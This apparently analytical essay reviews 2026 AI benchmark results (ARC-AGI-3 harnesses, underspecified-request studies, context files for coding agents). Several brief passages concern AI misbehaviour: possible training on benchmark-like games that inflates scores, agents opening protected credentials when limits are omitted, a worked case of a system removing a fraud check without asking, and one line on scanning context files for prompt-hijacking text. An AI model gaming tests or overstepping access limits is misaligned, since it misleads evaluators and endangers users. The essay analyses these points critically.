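If people finish a level in 10 actions and the system takes 20, the system scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% on that level. Taking 100 actions would give it 1%, but ARC Prize stops a run that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works. A system that beats the human baseline gets a small bonus on that level, but no game can score more than 100%.

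Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that finishes the first three levels in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. If it took twice as many actions as people on each of those levels, it would score a quarter of that, or 10%. The overall score is the average across all games.

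The scale is harsh on people too, because someone who never finishes a level gets no points for it, while the baseline includes only those who did finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human figure, but the scoring rule would lead one to expect an average well below 100%.

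Very different performances can also produce the same score. A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing most games perfectly and failing the rest.

### From below 1% to 100%

Henry and colleagues report that the best model at the launch in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. These figures use a revised scoring rule. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original rule used the second-best of ten players as the baseline, and Google's model came first under it, but every score was still below 1%.

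The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to explain why. The models had many of the facts they needed but framed the problem badly. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the key that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two to work out their purpose. In another game, it pursued the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted its moves as a result.

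Scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the table lists the later scores. The standard harness keeps only a model's own notes, while the adapter preserves its reasoning.

| Model, 2026 | Semi-private games, standard | Semi-private games, adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | not reported |
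| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The October and November figures for the standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. If the standard harness produced 81.2%, the 97.7% must have come from the adapter.

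Astra's efficiency is as impressive as its score. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they could win. In a run with the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. Astra turned such observations into a theory of the game faster than most people, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do at all.

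### What the adapter gives a model

Before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained that the test was unfair to its models. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it could hardly play ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found in the logs that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each view of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could never look back over more than about 42 views.

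OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products, one that retained the reasoning and one that used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

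François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he said that harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format were off limits, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. It keeps the standard one because that harness treats all companies' models alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win with no more help than the standard harness gives.

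TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes a harder line, pointing out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. It also warns against the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. That warning is right, but the headline gives the harness too much credit. The adapter contains no information about any game and only lets a model remember what it worked out itself, which the human testers could also do.

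The standard harness does test whether a model can predict what it will need later and write it down, which a system must do to learn a job from its own notes. Astra was much worse at this than at the games. One of ARC Prize's results fits this explanation. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort, perhaps because when it couldn't reason privately, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

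But writing notes is a different ability from finding out what a game is about. The adapter scores are a better measure of the latter, and they show that several current models can do it almost every time. The ranking of models also depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 with the adapter but scores 11 points lower without it, as people who think generality is relative to helpers would expect.

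### Strategies supplied by hand

A harness can also contain a lot of its builders' thinking. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. One, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its moves. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

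Henry and colleagues conclude that a model can win with "the right handcrafted strategy", but that such strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. If a general ability to explore had produced the 97.1%, it should have helped on BP35 too. But neither game was among the three that the builders had worked from, so they can't have written out the solution to TR87. More likely, they supplied a method that happened to suit it, and that method is still a large part of what a player is supposed to find.

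ARC Prize excludes purpose-built harnesses from its official results because it wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not the intelligence of the people who prepared it. It argues that a future AGI won't need people to set it up for each new task. It also released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made, to show that a public score can mean little. It publishes a separate list for harness builders because it expects their most general ideas to end up inside commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique for prompting GPT-3.

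ARC Prize's competition allows purpose-built systems. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize's account of the first milestone prize, Tufa Labs' earlier entry used a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem and wrote Python to investigate it. By ARC Prize's reasoning, the people who design a purpose-built system deserve part of the credit for its score.

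If needing a purpose-built harness counts against a model, it matters whether the model could build one itself. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this by having each model write its own harness, play five public games with it, and revise it twice after studying the records. They then tried every version on the other 20 public games, which the models had not used for the revisions. Across 27 attempts, the harnesses scored from zero to nearly 100%. On average, the two revisions added 8.4 points on the five practice games and 2.8 on the other 20, but the 2.8-point gain is too small to distinguish from zero.

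Human engineers have built harnesses that reach 100% on the public games with some of the same models, so there was plenty of room to improve. The models were weak at learning from experience. They always kept their latest version, even when an earlier one had done better. Picking the version that scored best on the five practice games would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.5 points. Dwarkesh Patel had a similar complaint about his AI editors, which worked well enough at first but didn't get better with practice.

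### Whether a high score requires exploration

Liew (2026) argues in *Explore Before You Solve* that the public games don't test what they are meant to. Liew examined all 25 and reports that trivial methods "reach" every one. A single blind action reaches ten, pressing one button 50 to 200 times reaches another eight, and methods nearly as simple reach the rest. A software fault also lets a player bypass 18 of the games in one step. If this is right, a program could do well on the public set without working out the goal.

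There are good reasons to doubt that Liew's methods finish whole games. The paper reports a score of 21.16% for a small agent that solved 4 of the 25 games. Under ARC Prize's rule, no game can earn more than 100%, so four games can earn at most 16%. Giving each of the four games the maximum score for one level, 1.15² or about 132%, produces Liew's figure. In FT09, the agent won immediately after an error message in all four runs, and Liew says the cause is unconfirmed. Passing an opening level by luck would not be surprising either, since Henry and colleagues designed the tutorials so that random play could sometimes get through. They also ran random play for a million steps to check that it couldn't beat the later levels.

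The paper gives a better reason for caution when it describes a competition entry that exhaustively tried sequences of moves. The entry scored 30% on Kaggle's public leaderboard, which covers only some of the evaluation games. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same on the semi-private games in July. A middling score is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Astra's results are harder to explain by exhaustive search, because the moves it made to discover the rules counted against it, and it still used fewer moves than people did.

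Practice is a more serious worry, because once the format was public, any company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. Henry and colleagues think something like this had already happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, by accident or on purpose. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, it called the number 3 green. This matches ARC's colour code, but nobody had told the model about the code or that it was taking an ARC test.

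The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the launch. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It could state the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though the pattern can't show what Anthropic trained on.

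Astra may have had such practice too. If so, its victory is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar situation, and would count for less under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which discounts skill that comes from preparation. Astra would still have had to work out the aim of each hidden game. Many people also come to the test prepared, having played video games for years.

### What the games leave out

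ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. The foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove that. The games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, which Faisal writes will test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

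These limits seem about right, but the result still matters. It refutes the idea that AI systems can only work on problems whose goal and rules a person has spelled out. Anyone who thinks, like Herbert Roitblat, that framing a problem is most of the work of solving it now has to say which part of framing AI systems still can't do. Astra had to decide which shapes on the screen mattered, what the controls were for and what the end state should look like. In the spring, the best models could not do this even when they had noticed the relevant details.

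The result is less useful to people who think a general system must learn on the job. Astra learned each game very efficiently, but people typically spent about seven minutes on one, and players did not need to remember anything from one game to the next. Chen and colleagues can count Astra's success as further evidence of breadth, although they never thought that a general intelligence had to find its own goals. The result also does not refute the argument that programs cannot judge relevance in an open-ended world, because a grid with 4,096 cells and seven kinds of action is plainly a small world in Jaeger and colleagues' sense, even if the player has to discover how it works.

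Ordinary work also lacks some of the help that even these games provide. Everything a player needs is on the screen or a few moves away, whereas only a manager may know why a shop's refunds are late. The player can undo a bad move, and reaching a new level shows that a move was good. Most importantly, an ARC-AGI-3 game always has a goal to find, because a designer put it there. If the shop's owner hasn't decided how much fraud to accept in return for faster refunds, a system can't find the answer by exploring.

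## What happens when a request leaves things out

People at work often leave necessary details out of their requests, and several groups of researchers have studied how AI systems respond. The researchers usually take a task that a model can do with full instructions, remove some of the instructions, and measure how much worse the model does.

The drop in performance is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Failing because private context is missing doesn't show that a system lacks ability, but a capable system should notice what is missing and either look for it or ask.

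### The requests developers really write

Researchers usually test coding agents on SWE-bench or one of its successors. These benchmarks give the agent a problem report and the code from an open-source project, then run tests to check whether its fix works. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with 718 opening requests from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes adding a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark reports contained so little.

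Kim and colleagues then turned 381 benchmark problems into barer requests like these. A language model sorted each report into parts, such as the failure, the steps to reproduce it and the behaviour the user wanted. It also rewrote the text in the casual style of the real requests. The code and the tests stayed the same, so any difference in results came from the request.

Seven models each tried every problem three times. On average they solved 46.8% of the problems with the original reports and 40.4% with the realistic requests, a drop of 6.4 percentage points. Every model's score fell by between 4 and 8 points. The ranking also changed. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, so a developer who chose a model by its score on the original reports might choose the wrong one.

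In further tests with four of the models, most of the loss on bug reports came from leaving out the desired behaviour. Removing the links, the software details and the steps to reproduce the failure lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether, but then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8. Casual wording made no consistent difference. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for wanting the feature, which raised scores by 3.4 points. Only about 5% of real requests included this kind of information.

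Suppose a developer writes that a program crashes on empty input and asks for a fix. Returning an empty result or showing an error message would stop the crash, but the benchmark's tests may accept only one of them. If the rest of the code shows how the project handles such cases, the answer is recorded context and a good engineer would find it. If not, the engineer would have to ask, and the agents in this experiment had nobody to ask. The 8 points therefore reflect both poor searching and unlucky guesses, in unknown proportions. One hint of poor searching is that the agents took less than 2% more steps on average when they had less information, so they don't seem to have looked much harder for what was missing.

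Memorization may also have made the drop look smaller than it would be on new problems. Kim and colleagues took their problems from two sources, one of which was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested had seen at least some of that benchmark's problems and solutions in training. A model that has memorized the original repair doesn't need the user to describe it.

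All seven models that Kim and colleagues tested, including the better ones, lost between 10% and 16% of their original score. The study did not include the strongest models of the summer, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

### Shorter briefs for office work

OpenAI ran a similar experiment on a much wider range of jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property sales. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which.

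The prompts normally contain everything the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to find a task's context and decide what to work on, so for one experiment they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and details of the format.

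GPT-5 did worse with the short prompts, and Patwardhan and colleagues say it struggled especially to figure out the context. They show the size of the drop only in a chart, and they used an earlier version of the tasks, so the result can't be compared directly with their main scores. The result is also for a model from 2025. The best model in the original study matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons, while the best score in Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 update on *GDPval* was roughly 74%.

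Some of what they removed was fair to remove. The location of a figure in an attached spreadsheet is recorded context, which a capable assistant should be able to find by reading the file, but the format a client wants may be private. The experiment also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage because its human competitors had worked with full knowledge of the job. Nobody asked a second group of professionals to work from the short prompts.

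### Medical advice

The gap can be much larger when the public has to supply the facts. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the correct care in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for the people using them.

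Missing information explains only part of this. Users often left out important symptoms, but the models also often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then didn't include in the answer. In those cases, the user's omission isn't evidence that the model lacked context.

The omitted symptoms are still a fair test of the models, because users had the scenario in front of them and could have answered questions about it immediately. Good doctors ask when the pain started and whether it has spread, rather than waiting for patients to volunteer everything. But no doctors interviewed the same participants, so the study can't show how much better a doctor would have done. All three models date from the spring of 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how people would fare with a current one.

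### Deleting details from long jobs

Researchers can test whether an agent notices missing information by giving it someone to ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *LHAW* with tasks from three benchmarks, which cover office work in a simulated company, coding, and choosing among many online tools. A language model identified the important details in each request and deleted one or two. Trial runs then showed whether agents could complete the tasks without them.

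The final set has 285 altered requests. The agents in the trial runs always failed on 121 of them, so Pu and colleagues call the missing information in those requests "outcome-critical". The agents reliably guessed the missing information in another 70, and results varied in the remaining 94. One of the altered office tasks, slightly reworded here, is an example.

| Original request | Altered request |
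|---|---|
| Go to the attendance folder. Work out each employee's total earnings from April's attendance file and the list of salary rates. Make a payroll spreadsheet with columns for names and total earnings. | Go to the attendance folder. Use April's attendance file and the list of salary rates. Make a payroll spreadsheet with columns for names and total earnings. |

Pu and colleagues expect a good agent to ask which calculation to perform. This seems wrong, because the column heading already gives the answer and an office worker who asked would seem slow to understand.

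In another task, the user wants the top row of a spreadsheet in a particular sky blue, and one altered version leaves out the colour. The agent can't infer the colour from the request, so it has to ask. Another version asks for "an appropriate color", which most people would take as permission to choose. An agent that picked green would arguably have done what the user asked, but it would still fail the original task's requirement.

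Vague wording was harder to handle than a missing detail. In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash on the office tasks, the agent succeeded on 29.6% of requests with a deleted detail and 19.2% of those with a vague phrase such as "the file" in its place. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents confidently misread the vague phrase, whereas they may notice that a deleted detail is missing. Their final set uses only deletions, so it may be easier for agents than real users' requests.

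In the main experiment, a language model played the user. It had the original request and answered questions about the missing parts, but told the agent to use its own judgment about anything else. The table shows three of the five models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full request | Solved with a gap and nobody to ask | Solved with a gap and a user to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
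|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, online tools | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, online tools | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, online tools | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, coding | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

(In coding, some tasks appear in several altered versions but only once in the full-request column. That is probably how GPT-5.2 could do better with a gap than without one.)

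Asking raised the average for all five models from 44% to 73% with the online tools. It helped much less in the office tasks, where the average rose from 30% to 37%. Those tasks were hard for the agents even with full instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 73% of its attempts with the online tools but only 11% of its coding attempts, so a general inability to ask can't explain why it rarely did so when coding. It may have expected to find the answer in the code. This was often reasonable, since it solved more of the altered coding tasks without help than GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-5.2 ended up well ahead by asking.

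But a high rate of asking doesn't prove that a model has noticed anything. In a separate test on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of attempts when the gap was critical to the outcome and in 58% when it was harmless. When instructed to plan first, it asked in 77% of the critical cases and 88% of the harmless ones. An agent that could tell the difference perfectly would ask in all of the critical cases and none of the harmless ones, whereas GPT-5.2 asked often in both.

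### Missing goals, sources and limits

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured the effect of each kind of gap separately. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version had full instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the information about which sources and tools to use, or the limits on what the agent could do was unclear or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried every version three times in each of four harnesses, making 20,160 attempts in all.

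An attempt succeeded only if the agent finished the job and stayed within the limits in the full version of the request. The table gives averages over all models and harnesses. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate.

| Version of the request | Finished the job | Stayed within the limits | Did both | Estimate for both if somebody had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
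| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Sources and tools unclear | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Sources and tools missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits unclear | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The 0% for missing limits is nearly meaningless as a measure of ability. In one task, the agent has to find times for a meeting with a customer. The full version forbids it to open a "validation packet" that contains protected credentials. The version with missing limits drops the ban and invites the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that does so fails for breaking a rule that nobody told it about, which a careful person could easily have done too.

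The results for missing goals are much more informative. In one task, the full version asks the agent to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal only names the file and lists some things the agent must not touch, so the agent can only ask what the user wants. Because nobody replied, an agent that stopped to ask would normally count as failing to finish. Some of the failures in the second column were therefore the right response.

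Huang and colleagues correct for this by replacing the result of every attempt that included a question with the average result for the same model, harness and task under full instructions:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F, averaged over all attempts

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate with full instructions. The method favors the agent because it assumes one question would get the agent everything it lacked.

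Even so, the estimate for missing goals rises only to 36.6%. If the agents had asked in every attempt, it would have reached 76.5%. By the formula, a gain of 24 points requires questions in at least 24% of attempts, and probably in about a third, since an agent with full instructions succeeds only about three-quarters of the time. In most of the remaining attempts, the agent had no proper goal and didn't ask for one. This is a weakness that can't be explained by the information being private.

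The choice of harness made a large difference. Across the six incomplete versions, agents using the same five models asked in 26.6% of attempts in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. Switching from a harness called OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete requests by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A failure to ask is therefore not a fixed property of a model. People who think generality is relative to helpers could fairly say that testers should also report the harness's instructions about when to interrupt the user.

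Good performance on complete requests was also a poor guide to performance on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models came first and second with full instructions, but fourth and fifth on the average of the six incomplete versions.

### When a question is worth asking

A system that asked about everything would be as annoying as one that never asked. A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. Let p be the chance that a guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. If the user's answer settles the matter, the system should ask whenever:

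p × L > c

Suppose each question costs the owner of the shop with the late refunds £5 in time and irritation. The other figures are invented too.

| What the system doesn't know | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shade of blue for a spreadsheet's top row | 90% | £2 | £1.80 | £5 | Guess |
| Whether large refunds can go out without a fraud check | 30% | £2,000 | £600 | £5 | Ask |

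Whether a system should ask about a missing detail depends on the chance of error multiplied by the damage the error would do. The system will almost certainly get the shade of blue wrong, but the owner can change it in a moment. It will probably get the fraud check right, but not asking would be reckless because a mistake there could do serious harm. A system that asks only when it is very unsure will therefore ask about the shade of blue and guess at the fraud check.

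Under this rule, failing to notice a gap means greatly underestimating the chance of a mistake. Suppose the system estimates only a 0.2% chance that removing the fraud check is a mistake. It calculates an expected cost of £4, which is less than the £5 cost of asking, so it removes the check. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimated chance is 150 times too low. Better reasoning about when to interrupt people would not help this system, because it hasn't detected anything to ask about.

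In practice, a system can often also prepare a change without making it, or carry on with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. These options reduce L or c, so the system can ask fewer questions without taking more risk.

Models ask fewer questions when they are told that the user is busy. In one set of 300 attempts, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. It asked 266 questions, and having a user to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points. In another set, they told it that the user was a busy executive. It asked 124 questions, and the gain was 16.7 points. That is about one point for every seven questions, while the 142 extra questions to the waiting user added about one point for every 16. Sonnet seems to have dropped many of its less useful questions when the user was busy, along with some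 that it needed.

### Training a model to choose its questions

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question more generally, as the result the assistant can expect if it hears the answer and then does its best, minus the result it can expect if it does its best now. If a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The question about the wood is probably worth more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

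They used this idea to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details in each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. Another language model played the user. It could see the full description but answered only what Qwen asked. At the end, Qwen wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that the description included.

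With one question allowed for each hidden detail, Qwen recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards. The training therefore taught it to ask better questions without making it better at guessing.

When the trained versions of Qwen could choose how many questions to ask, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to use their full allowance.

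Pranav M R and colleagues then tried the trained and untrained models on 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered as many of the model's questions as they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. The trained model's questions also improved the pictures nearly twice as much, though both gains were small. On a computer measure of similarity to the photograph, where identical images score 1, the questions raised the score by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one.

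The trained model's questions were longer, and people wrote longer answers to them. The average conversation grew from about 195 words to 267, although people finished each picture about a minute and a half sooner. Counting questions alone would therefore exaggerate how much effort the training saved.

These results are good evidence that language models can learn to ask for what they need. A small model improved greatly by practising with a simulated user, and the improvement carried over to real people. The results are weaker evidence against Jaeger and colleagues' argument that no algorithm can judge relevance, because the details that matter in a photograph are fairly predictable. Qwen had seen hundreds of descriptions of the same kind, but no such collection exists for the reasons one shop's refunds might be late.

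The people in this study also had an unusually easy job as users, because they could look at the photograph throughout and every question about it had an answer. Many real users discover what they want only when they see a first attempt, as Ethan Mollick did when he asked for a fun website and got a children's game. *SWE-Interact*, by Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, comes closer to this with a coding test in which a simulated user starts with vague instructions, then reveals more requirements as it inspects the agent's work. But that user is also following a plan, unlike a shop owner who has never thought about how much fraud to accept.

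### Whether people would do better

None of these experiments gave human workers the same incomplete jobs as the models. Kim, Pu, Huang and their colleagues tested only AI agents on the altered requests, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested only GPT-5. In the studies of medical advice and pictures, people took part as users, and no human expert did the model's job. The study of problems like the car wash did compare people with models, but only on short questions that had two possible answers and required only common knowledge.

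People would surely do much better in some cases. Few office workers given a file name and no task would start producing something. But people also guess wrong about what their managers want, especially when the manager is busy or bad-tempered. A new employee told to use any material that appears useful might well open the validation packet.

A fair comparison would give experienced workers the same altered requests, files and person to ask as the AI systems, and score them by the same rules. The results would help show which gaps a capable solver can fill by looking, which it has to ask about, and which the test's designers were wrong to count against anyone. They would also show how often people ask needless questions. GPT-5.2 asked about 58% of the harmless gaps in one test. That may be excessive, but nobody knows how many a conscientious accountant would ask about in her first week.

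## Can systems gather the context of a job for themselves?

Much of what people leave out of a request is written down somewhere. An accountant in her first week can read last year's books before asking anyone a question, and so can an AI system with access to the same folder. The leading systems of late 2026 are good at finding recorded context but less reliable at working out what it means for the job. Several tests suggest that this weakness now causes more failures than missing information does.

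### How an agent looks for context

An agent usually begins by listing the files it can open and searching them for words from the request. On a coding job, it might read the failing function, find what else in the program uses it, and run the project's tests. On an office job, it might search a mailbox, open an attachment and compare two spreadsheets. Some of these steps produce facts that nobody had written down, such as what a program does when run on an empty file.

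In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two companion apps to learn how to light the keys and detect turns of the knob, then wrote six games that worked on the first try. When he asked it to start a business, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. In both cases, Mollick supplied only the goal and Fable found the facts. The keyboard was a favourable case, though, because the apps could already control it, so their code had to contain the information Fable needed.

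Coding agents also receive some context without searching for it. Many software projects include a file for agents, often named AGENTS.md, that describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several ways of loading such files. Google's Gemini CLI combines instructions from three levels, but only if the user trusts the folder. Mistral's Vibe puts the main file in the prompt and adds a subfolder's file only when the model reads something in that subfolder, which saves space in the context window. Hermes scans every context file for text meant to hijack the model, and blocks the whole file if it finds any. An agent that reads widely needs some protection of this kind.

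### Whether written notes help coding agents

Two studies in 2026 found that agents solve about as many problems without an AGENTS.md file as with one, though a human newcomer would probably welcome the file.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 new tasks from 12 little-known projects whose developers had written context files. The agents tried each task with the developers' file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. The generated files also made no significant difference to success on 300 older tasks from well-known projects, and they raised costs by 20% or more on both sets of tasks.

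The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help the agents reach the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 Mini, wasted steps searching for the context file and rereading it when its contents were already in the prompt.

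Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how agents received the notes. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) worked on real changes to three projects, with three attempts at each task under each condition. Attempts counted as successful if they passed hidden tests.

| How the agent received notes | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
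|---|---|---|
| No notes | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement. His examination of the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent built the optimisation that the task required but introduced a bug. In another, the maintainers wanted the program to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the agent had it wait for a failure and try again. Khatri attributes such failures to a lack of engineering skill rather than a lack of facts about the project. That is clearly right about the bug but less clear in the second case, because someone who knew how the maintainers felt about failed logins might have chosen correctly.

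The notes helped most when they contained something that would take a long time to find out. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without it, and the time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The success rate didn't improve, and the comparison covers only five tasks, but a person paying for the agent's time would still want the warning.

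In every condition of these studies, the agents could read the code itself, so the experiments measured only what a summary adds to that, not whether agents can do without context. Gloaguen and colleagues also used a model to turn vague task descriptions into detailed ones, which removed some of the gaps that a file might have filled. Both studies tested whether the code worked, not whether it followed the project's conventions, although Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using context files mainly for unusual conventions. Written notes can also be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a guide to a library of agent skills that gave three inconsistent counts, and recommends maintaining such notes as carefully as software settings.

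### Freelance projects with a complete brief

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do whole jobs that clients have paid people to do. Its 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, are worth $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

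| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the release in 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

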